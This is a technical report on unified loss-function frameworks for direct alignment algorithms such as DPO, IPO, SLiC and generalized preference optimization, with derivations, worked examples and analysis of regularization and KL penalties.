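# Unified loss-function frameworks for direct alignment algorithms

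## What direct alignment losses share

Direct alignment algorithms fit a language model to human preferences by training it with a single supervised loss on a fixed collection of comparisons between responses. The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), first fits a separate model that scores responses, then uses reinforcement learning to raise the scores of the language model's responses. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) named the class of direct alignment algorithms in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. Its best-known member is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*. Lambert recalls in *Lecture 6* of an online course on RLHF that many groups were struggling at the time to reproduce RLHF in the open.

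Dozens of variants followed, and later papers argued that the variants are really one method. *Suan* (2026), a paper on safety training, cites "many unified frameworks" as showing that most direct alignment algorithms optimize one general objective. Such claims are easy to make because most of the losses come from, or imitate, a single derivation, which is short enough to give in full.

### From preference pairs to a reward

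A language model assigns a probability π(y|x) to every possible response y to a prompt x. The model being trained is called the policy, π_θ, where θ denotes its weights. Training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which minimizes −log π_θ(y|x) over examples of good responses, where log is the natural logarithm throughout. A frozen copy of the resulting model serves as the reference model, π_ref.

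A preference pair consists of a prompt and two responses to it, the one a judge chose (y_w) and the one the judge rejected (y_l). The judge can be a person or a program. In one experiment, Rafailov and colleagues sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 film-review openings and ranked them with a sentiment classifier, which gave six pairs per opening. In another, they used a public set of 170,000 dialogues with human labels.

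To turn comparisons into something a model can maximize, RLHF relies on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It supposes that each response has a hidden score r(x,y), the reward, and that only the difference between two rewards affects the choice:

p(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

A reward difference of 0 means an even split, a difference of 1 means 73% of judgments go to the response with the higher reward, and a difference of 2 means 88%. Fitting a reward model means minimizing −log σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)) over the pairs. Adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change this loss, and the derivation of DPO depends on that fact.

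Bradley-Terry is an assumption about people's preferences, and it can be false. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, state that it holds exactly when the log-odds of the preferences sum to zero around every triangle of responses. Suppose that 73% of raters prefer A to B and 73% prefer B to C. Under Bradley-Terry, 88% must then prefer A to C. If only 73% do, the raters still rank the responses consistently, but no assignment of rewards reproduces those percentages, so a larger network does not help.

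### The optimum and the vanishing normalizer

With a reward in hand, RLHF looks for the policy π that maximizes

E[r(x,y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here E is the average over responses that the policy generates. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) over those responses, and the positive number β controls how strongly the objective penalizes moving away from the reference model. The penalty keeps the policy in the region where the reward model is accurate and preserves some variety in the output. Because text consists of discrete tokens, engineers cannot differentiate this objective directly, so they use reinforcement learning.

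On paper, though, the problem has an exact solution. Dividing the objective by −β turns it into a minimization and lets both terms fit inside one logarithm:

minimize E[ log ( π(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β)) ) ].

The denominator is not a probability distribution, since it need not sum to one. Dividing it by its own sum over all responses, Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β), makes it one; call the result π_r. The correction leaves behind a term −log Z(x), which does not depend on π. What remains to minimize is KL(π ‖ π_r), and a KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions coincide. The optimal policy is therefore

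π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x).

In words, the best policy is the reference model with each response's probability scaled up or down according to its reward. Researchers knew this formula well before DPO but could do little with it, because Z(x) runs over every response the model could possibly write. Rafailov and colleagues solved it for the reward instead:

r(x,y) = β log π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) + β log Z(x).

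Put this expression into Bradley-Terry for both responses of a pair. They answer the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same β log Z(x), and the subtraction removes it. Writing π_θ in place of the unknown optimal policy and taking the negative log-likelihood of the recorded choices gives the DPO loss:

L_DPO = −E[ log σ( β log π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x) − β log π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x) ) ].

The average now runs over the dataset, so training needs no reward model and no sampling from the policy. Lambert's implementation takes four lines of code.

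In theory, a reward of this special form can represent the preferences and optimal policy of any reward. Two rewards that differ only by a function of the prompt produce the same preferences and the same optimal policy, and Rafailov and colleagues prove that every such group of equivalent rewards contains exactly one of the form β log π/π_ref. The proof assumes that the reference model gives every response some probability and that the policy can be any distribution, but a real network with finitely many weights can reach only some distributions. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) describes DPO in that case as projecting the true reward onto the set of rewards that the network can express, so equivalence with two-stage RLHF is no longer guaranteed.

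Early results were nonetheless good. On summaries of Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as judge, DPO beat the human-written reference about 61% of the time. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm, did so 57% of the time at its best sampling temperature. The models had at most 6 billion parameters, and Rafailov and colleagues had barely tuned β for the comparison.

### Notation and a worked pair

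Four quantities recur below. The log-ratio of a response is log π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), which measures how much more likely the response is under the policy than under the reference model. The implicit reward is β times the log-ratio. The margin, ρ, is the log-ratio of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. The coefficient β scales the margin in the loss. For example, the DPO loss on a pair is ℓ(βρ), where ℓ(z) = log(1 + e^(−z)).

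In this report, ℓ always stands for a loss applied to the margin, and f for the generator of a divergence, the convex function that defines a measure of difference between two distributions. Notation varies across papers. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues write g for ℓ, while Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) write f for ℓ in *Generalized Preference Optimization*. Wills and colleagues write τ for β.

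A smaller β lets the policy move further from the reference model. If raters favour the chosen response with probability p, the DPO loss on that pair is lowest when βρ equals the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). For p of 73% the log-odds are about 1, so the ideal margin ρ is about 1 at β = 1 and 10 at β = 0.1. A margin of 1 multiplies the reference model's odds of chosen against rejected by 2.7, while a margin of 10 multiplies them by about 22,000. Rafailov and colleagues used a β of 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarization.

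Take a single pair with unrealistically large probabilities (those of real responses are minute, but only ratios enter the loss):

| | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Probability under the reference model | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Probability under the policy | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Ratio of policy to reference | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Log-ratio | 0.405 | −0.288 |
| Implicit reward at β = 0.1 | 0.041 | −0.029 |

The margin is ρ = 0.405 + 0.288 = 0.693, which is ln 2. At β = 0.1, the scaled margin is 0.069 and the DPO loss is log(1 + e^(−0.069)), or about 0.659. At the start of training, when the policy still equals the reference model, the margin is 0 and the loss is ln 2, which matches the margin in this example only by coincidence.

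The policy in this example gives both responses the same probability, yet the margin is positive. As Wills and colleagues point out, a positive margin means only that the ratio of the chosen response's probability to the rejected one's has risen compared with the reference model, here from one half to one. For the policy to favour the chosen response, the margin must exceed the reference model's bias towards the rejected one, and in this pair both equal ln 2. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that, for a related loss with a fixed target margin, the target must be large enough to overcome that bias on every pair in the data.

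The margin also does not determine the probabilities themselves. A policy that gave both responses a probability of 0.01 would have ratios of 0.5 and 0.25, with the same margin and the same loss, although the chosen response would have lost half its probability. Lambert gives a practical example from a DPO run on Olmo, an open model with 1 billion parameters, in which the gap between the two rewards widens while the log-probability of the chosen response can still fall.

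The gradient makes the mechanism plain:

∇L_DPO = −E[ β · σ(−βρ) · ( ∇log π_θ(y_w|x) − ∇log π_θ(y_l|x) ) ].

A training step moves against this gradient, so the bracketed term raises the chosen response's log-probability and lowers the rejected one's, and σ(−βρ) scales the change. This factor is 0.5 at a margin of zero, 0.483 for the worked pair, and close to zero once the scaled margin is large, so pairs that the policy still orders wrongly get more weight. Rafailov and colleagues report that a naive version without the factor can make the model degenerate.

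### Four meanings of "unified"

A claim to unify direct alignment losses can mean that they have the same algebraic form, the same optimum, the same gradient up to a weight, or the same measured performance. Each of these needs a different kind of evidence, and the following sections assess which of them each framework shows.

The easiest shared property to establish is algebraic form. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues write the general loss as the average of ℓ(βρ) for a convex ℓ. They obtain two well-known alternatives to DPO this way, identity preference optimization (IPO) with a squared function and sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC) with a hinge. The form alone doesn't determine much about training. For example, ℓ(z) = z is convex, but minimizing it drives the policy towards the rejected response. The form also excludes pointwise losses, which push each response's score separately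 and so are not functions of the margin.

Tang and colleagues prove that the policy that globally minimizes the average of ℓ(βρ) is the one RLHF would reach with a reward model fitted by the same ℓ. This equivalence holds for each ℓ separately, and different choices of ℓ generally lead to different optimal policies. Where Bradley-Terry holds, the logistic loss recovers the true reward up to a constant. The squared loss instead recovers, again up to a constant, the probability that a response beats a random response from the dataset, which leads to a different policy. The theorem also covers only global minimizers, and Tang and colleagues warn that arguments of this kind may fail for training that only descends locally.

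By the chain rule, the gradient on one pair for any differentiable ℓ is βℓ′(βρ) times the same difference of log-probability gradients that appears in DPO. On the worked pair, the size of ℓ′ is 0.483 for DPO, 1 for the hinge loss and 1.86 for the squared loss, and all three losses push the policy in the same direction. Over a batch, however, the losses weight the pairs in different proportions, so their total updates can point in different directions.

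How the losses compare in experiments depends on what the experimenters hold fixed. Tang and colleagues trained summarization models with several choices of ℓ over a wide range of β and found similar peak quality at similar KL divergence, although the squared loss did best near β = 1 and most of the others near 10. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues compared three losses at seven values of β and three model sizes. At the same β, IPO stayed closer to the reference model than DPO or SLiC and suffered less from over-optimization, the decline in quality when training goes too far. The two results are compatible if changing ℓ acts in part like changing β. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) tuned a broader set of methods under one protocol and found that each performed about as well as DPO or worse. The gaps that remained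 after tuning appeared mainly on tasks of intermediate difficulty, so a tie on an easy benchmark is weak evidence that two losses are interchangeable.

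## Generalized preference optimization: deriving policy losses from classification losses

Generalized preference optimization (GPO), the framework of Tang and colleagues, turns a loss function for binary classification into a loss for training a policy. It builds on the observation that a reward model is a classifier that predicts which of two responses the rater chose. Statisticians have designed losses for such predictions for decades, and each is a candidate for aligning a language model.

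Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, had already linked two methods to classification. They described DPO as logistic regression on preference data and SLiC as almost a support vector machine, a classifier that seeks the boundary with the widest gap between two classes. GPO extends this link to a family of methods.

### From a classifier to a policy loss

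A pair of responses, y₁ and y₂, is labeled +1 if the rater prefers y₁ and −1 otherwise. A classifier scores the pair, and the score's sign is its prediction. The obvious measure of error is the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong sign and 0 for a right one. This loss is flat everywhere except at a score of zero, so its gradient cannot guide training. The standard remedy is a surrogate loss, a function ℓ of the label times the score that has a usable slope and is lower for correct predictions than for wrong ones.

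In general the score could depend on the two responses in any way. Tang and colleagues restrict it to a difference of rewards, r(y₁) − r(y₂), because RLHF maximizes a reward and so needs a single number for each response. This step does not assume the Bradley-Terry model. The label times the score now equals r(y_w) − r(y_l), whichever response came first, and the loss for the reward model is

E[ ℓ( r(y_w) − r(y_l) ) ].

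The last step is the substitution familiar from DPO: βρ replaces the reward difference, and the policy loss is E[ℓ(βρ)]. Tang and colleagues list six choices of ℓ, three of which had no counterpart in preference training at the time:

| Classification loss | ℓ(z), with z = βρ | Alignment method | Value on the worked pair | Best z if 73% of raters agree | Best z if 88% agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
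| Logistic | log(1 + e^(−z)) | DPO | 0.659 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Squared | (z − 1)² | IPO | 0.866 | 0.46 | 0.76 |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − z) | SLiC | 0.931 | 1 | 1 |
| Exponential | e^(−z) | none | 0.933 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Truncated quadratic | max(0, 1 − z)² | none | 0.866 | 0.46 | 0.76 |
| Savage | 1/(1 + e^z)² | none | 0.233 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

For the worked pair, z is 0.069. Its loss values cannot be compared between rows because the functions have different scales. At a margin of zero, the Savage loss is 0.25 and the hinge loss is 1.

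The last two columns come from a short calculation. If a fraction p of raters prefers the first response of a pair, the expected loss at score z is

C(z) = p · ℓ(z) + (1 − p) · ℓ(−z).

The logistic and Savage losses reach their minimum at the log-odds of p, and the exponential loss at half the log-odds. The squared and truncated quadratic losses reach it at 2p − 1. The hinge loss reaches it at 1 for any majority short of unanimity, so a pair that splits the raters 51 to 49 has the same ideal score as one that splits them 88 to 12.

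All six losses give the optimal score the same sign, and a condition on the slope of ℓ explains why. Convexity alone is not enough, as ℓ(z) = z showed, so Tang and colleagues also require ℓ′(0) < 0. The slope of C at zero is (2p − 1) · ℓ′(0), which is negative whenever most raters prefer the first response. Raising the score from zero then lowers the expected loss, and if ℓ is convex, the minimum must be at a positive score. The score that minimizes the surrogate loss therefore predicts the majority's choice, as minimizing the 0-1 loss would. Statisticians call this property Bayes consistency.

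### IPO and SLiC in their original form

The squared loss in the table is a rescaled version of the one that Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, introduced as IPO. They generalized the objective instead of the classification loss, and looked for the policy π that maximizes

E[ Ψ( p(y preferred to y′) ) ] − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

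Here y comes from the policy and y′ from μ, the distribution that produced the responses in the dataset; Ψ is any non-decreasing function, and τ plays the role of β in RLHF. If Ψ is the log-odds and Bradley-Terry holds, the optimal policy is that of RLHF and DPO. If Ψ leaves the probability unchanged, the result is IPO, whose loss on a pair is, up to a constant factor,

(ρ − 1/(2τ))².

The 2 in the target appears because each comparison enters the derivation twice, once as a win with a target of 1/τ and once in reverse order with a target of 0. Averaging the two squares gives a single square centred at 1/(2τ), halfway between the targets, plus a constant.

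GPO's version, (βρ − 1)², has its minimum at ρ = 1/β, so it matches the original when β = 2τ. The 2024 survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* uses (βρ − 1/2)², in which β equals τ. The conversion matters when comparing published settings because a coefficient of 0.1 means a target margin of 10 in GPO but 5 in the original. These margins correspond to a 22,000-fold and a 148-fold increase, respectively, in the odds of the chosen response over the rejected one.

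SLiC loses more in the reduction. The loss that Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, applied to human preferences was

max(0, δ − log π_θ(y_w|x) + log π_θ(y_l|x)) − λ log π_θ(y_ref|x),

where δ is a fixed margin, y_ref is a target response such as a human-written summary, and λ is a weight. Tang and colleagues note that they leave out the λ term. The hinge has changed too, because the original compares log-probabilities and has no reference model inside it. Liu and colleagues had put log-ratios in their place, which gives the hinge row of the table with β = 1/δ.

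On the worked pair, the policy gives both responses the same probability, so the original hinge, divided by δ to match the table's scale, is 1, compared with 0.931 for the version with log-ratios. With δ = 10, the original hinge reaches zero when the chosen response is about 22,000 times as likely as the rejected one. The log-ratio version reaches zero at about 11,000 times, because it requires a 22,000-fold increase over the reference model's odds, which were one half.

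In the original SLiC, only the λ term kept the policy close to the SFT model, and it did so without a second copy of the weights in memory. Omitting the term may make little difference, since Liu and colleagues dropped it from their own 770-million-parameter SLiC baseline because it had not significantly improved their results.

A table of losses also leaves out where the preference pairs come from. Zhao and colleagues used the same loss with two sources of pairs. When they trained directly on human comparisons of other models' summaries, the model's summaries kept getting longer. Training converged when the pairs were the model's own samples, ranked by a separate model. The ranking model rated the summaries above human-written ones 82.9% of the time for the best checkpoint trained on human comparisons, and 86.2% of the time for the model trained on its own samples.

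### The reward behind each loss

The best scores in the table assume that each pair can have its own score. A reward model has less freedom because, among three responses, only two of the three pairwise reward differences can vary independently. The fitted reward depends on ℓ. We assume that the two responses in each pair are drawn independently from μ, and p(y≻μ) denotes the probability that y beats a random draw from μ.

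For the squared loss, setting the derivative to zero gives r(y) = 2p(y≻μ) plus a constant. Tang and colleagues omit the factor of 2, but when β = 2τ, it is needed to recover the optimal policy of Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, which is proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(p(y≻μ)/τ).

For the logistic loss, the same step gives a condition that the reward must meet for every response y:

E[ σ(r(y) − r(y′)) ] = p(y≻μ), with y′ drawn from μ.

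If Bradley-Terry holds, the true reward satisfies this condition, and so does the true reward plus any constant. Any minimizer satisfies it even if Bradley-Terry fails. The left side increases with r(y), so the logistic loss ranks responses by p(y≻μ), as the squared loss does. The rewards from the two losses differ only in how far apart they place the responses.

The spacing can differ greatly. If three responses have true Bradley-Terry rewards of 5, 1 and 0, and μ samples them equally often, their win probabilities against μ are 0.825, 0.416 and 0.259. The logistic loss recovers the true gaps of 4 and 1, while the squared loss produces gaps of 0.82 and 0.32. Changing β rescales both gaps by the same factor, so it cannot change their ratio from 2.6 to 1 into the true 4 to 1.

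The squared loss used by IPO avoids the Bradley-Terry assumption, but it also makes the reward depend on the mix of responses in the dataset. If the best of the three responses accounts for 80% of the draws and the others for 10% each, the gaps become 0.92 and 0.11, even though the raters' preferences are unchanged. The logistic gaps stay at 4 and 1 as long as Bradley-Terry holds. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) writes IPO's optimal policy as an explicit function of the preference probabilities, μ and the reference model.

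Ranking by average win probability can contradict the majority on a particular pair. Suppose 55% of raters prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C and 90% prefer B to C. A wins both of its comparisons, but with equal sampling its average win probability is 0.55 and B's is 0.62, so both losses give B the higher reward. Bayes consistency for unconstrained pairwise scores therefore does not automatically extend to rewards. Tang and colleagues only conjecture that some of its consequences hold in practice, for example where Bradley-Terry is approximately true.

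### The equivalence theorem

By Theorem 1 of GPO (the equivalence with RLHF mentioned earlier), the policy that globally minimizes E[ℓ(βρ)] is also the optimal KL-regularized policy for a reward that globally minimizes E[ℓ(r(y_w) − r(y_l))].

The proof is a change of variables. As in DPO, every reward has an optimal policy, and every policy that gives some probability to each response the reference model can produce is optimal for its own implicit reward. Converting between a reward and its policy leaves the reward difference on every pair unchanged, so the loss stays the same. If some other policy had a lower loss than the one built from the loss-minimizing reward, its implicit reward would also have a lower loss than that reward, which is a contradiction. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues use this argument for the logistic loss and point out that it does not require Bradley-Terry. It also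 does not require ℓ to be convex.

The theorem requires both stages of the comparison to use the same ℓ, β and data, and a policy that can represent any distribution, which a real network cannot. It also assumes that a minimizer exists. If every recorded judgment of an isolated pair favours the same response, as must happen when only one rater has seen it, the logistic, exponential and Savage losses keep falling as the margin grows and never reach a minimum. The squared, hinge and truncated quadratic losses do reach one.

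Even where a minimizer exists, it may not be unique. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give an example with three responses that are equally likely under the reference model and a dataset that contains only the first two. The loss fixes the ratio between the probabilities of those two but does not constrain the third, so infinitely many policies minimize it. They prove that the minimizer is unique for IPO when the dataset and the reference model cover the same responses. This condition fails in practice because a preference dataset contains only a tiny fraction of what a language model could write, so the loss alone does not determine how much probability the policy gives to responses outside the dataset.

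### What convexity contributes

Tang and colleagues present all six losses as convex, but the Savage loss is not. With s = σ(−z), its second derivative is 2s²(1 − s)(2 − 3s), which is negative when s exceeds 2/3, or equivalently when z is below −ln 2 (about −0.69). Masnadi-Shirazi and Vasconcelos introduced the loss in *On the Design of Loss Functions for Classification* (2008), described it as non-convex, and valued its robustness to outliers. The slope is steepest at z = −ln 2 and shrinks toward zero as z falls further, so a pair that the policy gets badly wrong, perhaps because the rater clicked the wrong button, has little influence on training. At β = 0.1 the boundary is a margin of −6.9, where the odds of the chosen response have fallen to about a thousandth of their value under the reference model. Training starts at a margin of zero, so few pairs may ever reach that boundary.

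The mistake does little harm to the framework. Theorem 1 holds without convexity. The consistency theorem that Tang and colleagues cite assumes convexity, but the log-odds still minimizes the expected Savage loss and has the right sign. *Fisher Consistent Loss Functions and Applications* similarly shows that, for classification with many categories, some potentially non-convex losses still recover the best classifier and the class probabilities, although finding their global minimum remains hard.

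In *DPO Unchained*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) go further and argue that preference optimization does not need convexity. They prove that any strictly monotonic loss can be built from a model of human choice and a proper loss, meaning one whose expected value is lowest when the predicted probabilities are the true ones. The Savage loss is strictly monotonic, but the squared loss is not, because it rises again once z exceeds 1. Zhou and colleagues warn that such a rise can cause trouble in optimization. In ordinary classification, the rise penalizes correct predictions for being too confident. In alignment, however, a large margin also means that the policy has moved far from the reference model, which is a reason to penalize it.

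When the policy is a table with one adjustable logit (an unnormalized log-probability) for each complete response, every local minimum of a convex loss is a global one. The margin is then the difference of two logits plus a constant, so a convex function of the margin is also convex in the logits. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues rely on this in their uniqueness proof for IPO.

A language model, unlike such a table, generates a response token by token and normalizes the probabilities at every step. Once two responses diverge, their normalizers no longer cancel, so the margin is not linear even in the token logits, which are nonlinear functions of the network's weights. None of the six losses is convex in those weights in general, and gradient descent is not guaranteed to find the minimizer that Theorem 1 describes. When ℓ is convex, ℓ′ still never decreases as the margin grows, so among pairs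 whose margin the loss is still raising, those with lower margins get at least as large a gradient weight. The Savage loss breaks this rule at margins below −0.69.

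## How the shape of the loss sets the strength of regularization

Training starts at the reference model, where every margin is zero, and usually stops before reaching a minimum. How far the policy has moved by then depends on the slope of ℓ at the margins it passes through. Tang and colleagues study that slope near a margin of zero and at large margins, and the losses rank differently in the two analyses.

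### Near the reference model

Close to a margin of zero, a second-order Taylor expansion can stand in for a smooth ℓ:

E[ℓ(βρ)] ≈ ℓ(0) + ℓ′(0) · β · E[ρ] + ½ · ℓ″(0) · β² · E[ρ²].

Since ℓ′(0) is negative, the linear term falls as the margin grows, so minimizing it raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. The quadratic term is lowest when every margin is zero, so it pulls the policy back towards the reference model. Tang and colleagues call this pull offline regularization because it acts only on responses in the dataset.

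Completing the square turns the expansion, up to constants, into the squared loss of IPO with a different coefficient:

β′ = β · |ℓ″(0)/ℓ′(0)|.

The ratio measures how strongly a loss regularizes at a given β. Multiplying ℓ by a constant doesn't change the ratio. For each loss, the table lists the ratio, followed by the slope at larger values of z = βρ as a percentage of the slope at zero.

| Loss | ℓ′(0) | ℓ″(0) | Ratio | Slope left at z = 0.5 | at z = 1 | at z = 2 |
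|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | −1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 76% | 54% | 24% |
| Savage | −1/4 | 1/8 | 1/2 | 71% | 42% | 10% |
| Squared | −2 | 2 | 1 | 50% | 0 | −100% |
| Exponential | −1 | 1 | 1 | 61% | 37% | 14% |
| Truncated quadratic | −2 | 2 | 1 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Hinge | −1 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 0 |

By this measure, DPO at β = 0.1 should behave like IPO at β = 0.05, and the exponential loss should behave like IPO at the same β. The comparison depends on how a paper writes the IPO loss. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024), a follow-up from the same group, uses (z − 1/2)², whose ratio is 2, which is four times that of the logistic loss instead of twice.

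The expansion's quadratic term barely matters when z is small, because the slope has hardly changed. It matters once z approaches 1, but by then the terms that the expansion drops can matter too. For the exponential loss at z = 2, the expansion gives 1, while the true value is 0.14. The expansion is more accurate for the logistic loss, which has no cubic term. At the same point, it gives 0.19, while the true value is 0.13. For the hinge loss, the expansion contains no regularization, because the kink that stops training is at z = 1, away from the point of expansion.

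The logistic loss also splits exactly, without any approximation:

log(1 + e^(−z)) = ln 2 − z/2 + log cosh(z/2).

*Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2025) proves the corresponding result for the DPO loss averaged over all pairs. The raters' choices affect only the linear term. The last term is symmetric in the two responses and serves as the regularizer. It equals the KL divergence from a fair coin to a coin that lands heads with probability σ(z).

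Near zero this regularizer is about z²/8, in agreement with the Taylor expansion, and far from zero it is nearly linear. Its pull toward zero, ½ · tanh(z/2), approaches ½ but never reaches it, while the linear term pushes z upward with a constant ½. If a pair always carries the same label, the push is therefore always stronger than the pull. If only 73% of raters choose the first response, the net push drops to 0.23 and the two forces balance at z = 1, the log-odds. The squared loss splits in the same way, into 1 − 2z + z², but its pull of 2z grows without limit and matches the constant push of 2 at z = 1, even when every rater agrees.

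### At large margins

The slope at large margins divides the six losses into two groups. The logistic, exponential and Savage losses have no minimum on a consistently labelled pair, so they keep raising its margin, though ever more slowly. The hinge and truncated quadratic losses stop raising the margin at z = 1, and the squared loss lowers it beyond that point. Tang and colleagues conclude that these last three losses regularize more strongly at a fixed β.

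*Pairwise AUC Optimization Needs Corrective Power* (2026), a paper on training classifiers to rank positive examples above negative ones, shows that the gradients of the squared and truncated quadratic losses differ only by the contribution of pairs already past the margin. In preference training, the two losses are therefore identical until some pair passes z = 1. After that, the truncated loss stops pushing the pair, while the squared loss pulls it back.

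Tang and colleagues illustrate the division with a three-action bandit taken from Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, in which the policy chooses among three responses to a single prompt. The dataset contains three comparisons in equal proportion: y₁ beats y₂, y₂ beats y₃, and y₁ beats y₃. The reference model is uniform, β is 1, and the policy has one logit per response. Under the logistic, exponential and Savage losses, the policy converges to always choosing y₁. Under the other three losses, it stays closer to uniform.

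At the minimum of the squared loss, the log-ratios of neighbouring responses are 2/3 apart, which gives y₁ a probability of 56%, y₂ 29% and y₃ 15%. The hinge and truncated quadratic losses reach zero once neighbouring log-ratios are 1 apart, and a policy that starts from uniform puts about 67% on y₁ as it approaches that point. None of these losses guarantees a spread-out policy, because at β = 0.1 the gaps are ten times as large and even the squared loss gives y₁ a probability of 99.9%.

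Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that a policy shouldn't always choose a response that wins every comparison, because a unanimous record often reflects scarce data. If 80% of raters prefer y to y′ and three of them judge the pair, there is a 52% chance that all three agree. In that case, DPO's optimal policy gives the losing response zero probability, whatever the value of β. They suggest that two-stage RLHF suffers less from this because, in practice, the reward model underfits such data and never assigns the infinite rewards that a perfect fit would need. DPO has no separate reward model to underfit, although stopping training early can have a similar effect.

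### Offline regularization and the KL penalty

The KL penalty in RLHF averages over the policy's own responses, while offline regularization averages over the dataset's distribution, μ. Apart from that, the two penalties have the same gradient.

Write a(y) for the log-ratio of a response. The KL divergence is the average of a(y) over responses from π_θ, so a change in the weights affects it in two ways: it changes which responses the policy samples, and it changes a(y) itself. The second effect averages to zero because the probabilities must keep summing to one. The first leaves

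∇KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) = E[ a(y) · ∇log π_θ(y) ], with y drawn from π_θ.

Drawing responses from the policy, holding them fixed, and differentiating ½a(y)² gives the same expression. For two independent responses, the penalty ½ρ² has the gradient (a(y₁) − a(y₂)) · (∇log π_θ(y₁) − ∇log π_θ(y₂)). The cross terms average to zero, and the other two add up to twice the KL gradient. Tang and colleagues mistakenly omit the factor of 2 from the identity, which affects conversions between coefficients but not the direction of the update.

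*On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) returns to the single-response version because several open-source training libraries compute this gradient incorrectly. Programmers often differentiate an unbiased estimate of the KL divergence and expect an unbiased gradient. Differentiating the plain log-ratio gives a gradient that averages to zero, so it has no regularizing effect on average. Differentiating half its square gives the right gradient, even though the half-square is a biased estimate of the divergence. In the paper's tests on small tabular problems, the error of the correct estimator kept falling with more samples, while the errors of the faulty ones levelled off.

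The identity requires samples from the current policy. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) notes that the squared penalty gives a biased gradient once the samples come from an earlier version of the policy. A fixed preference dataset usually matches the current policy even less closely, since other models may have written its responses.

The offline penalty can be zero even when the KL divergence is large. In the worked pair, the reference model leaves a probability of 0.94 for all other responses. Suppose the policy keeps the pair's probabilities unchanged but moves the remaining 0.94 onto responses that together had only 0.094 under the reference model. The margin and the offline penalty are both zero, while the KL divergence is 0.94 · ln 10, or about 2.2. Guo and colleagues attribute DPO's insensitivity to absolute probabilities to this mismatch. Their regularizer would hold the policy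 to the reference model if it covered all possible responses, but on dataset pairs alone it constrains only probability ratios. They fix this by treating all unlabelled responses as one artificial response, whose probability is one minus the total probability of the labelled ones.

Tang and colleagues built a one-dimensional counterexample to show that lowering the offline penalty need not lower the KL divergence. Their reference model is a mixture of three Gaussians centred at −0.8, 0 and 0.8, each with standard deviation 0.1. The policy is the same mixture shifted by an adjustable amount c, and μ is a mixture of three narrower Gaussians at random positions between −1 and 1. The offline penalty and the KL divergence are both zero at c = 0, but the offline penalty has other local minima, some far from c = 0, where gradient descent can get stuck.

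For example, a shift of 0.8 moves two of the policy's peaks onto the reference model's peaks at 0 and 0.8, and moves the third to 1.6, where the reference model has almost no probability. If the samples from μ all lie near 0 and 0.8, none falls near the third peak, so the offline penalty stays below 0.17 even though the KL divergence is about 9.6.

Fine-tuning always starts at the equivalent of c = 0, where the two penalties agree, so the example does not prove that language models get stuck. Tang and colleagues tracked both penalties while training summarization models with the squared loss. The penalties rose together at large β but were only loosely related at small β, where the policy moved far from the reference model. In the region where they rose together, the KL divergence ranged from roughly 0.3 to 30 and the offline penalty from 0.03 to 3. Tang and colleagues concluded that the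 KL divergence varied much more. It did in absolute terms, but both quantities grew by a factor of 100.

### The 2024 experiments

The main test of GPO used a public dataset of human comparisons between summaries. Tang and colleagues trained a preference model with 11 billion parameters to serve as a ground truth they could query at will. They relabelled the dataset with this model and used it as the judge. The policies were smaller models from the same T5 family; the paper gives the size of its "large" model as both 700 million and 110 million parameters. They trained policies with each of the six losses over a wide range of β, at two learning rates, for 20,000 steps and evaluated a checkpoint every 2,000 steps. Each evaluation used 256 prompts to compare the policy with a fixed opponent that had been trained online against the judge.

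For every loss, the win rate rose with KL divergence and then fell, and the six curves had similar peaks. With 256 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so the experiment could not have detected small differences. Tang and colleagues discount the exponential loss's slight lead.

The losses did differ in how β mapped onto KL divergence, and here the two theories make different predictions:

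| Loss | Regularization predicted by the ratio | Predicted by the tail | KL observed at large β | Best β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared, truncated quadratic | strong | strong | lowest | about 1 |
| Exponential | strong | weak | high | about 10 |
| Logistic, Savage | medium | weak | high | about 10 |
| Hinge | none | strong | in between | about 10 |

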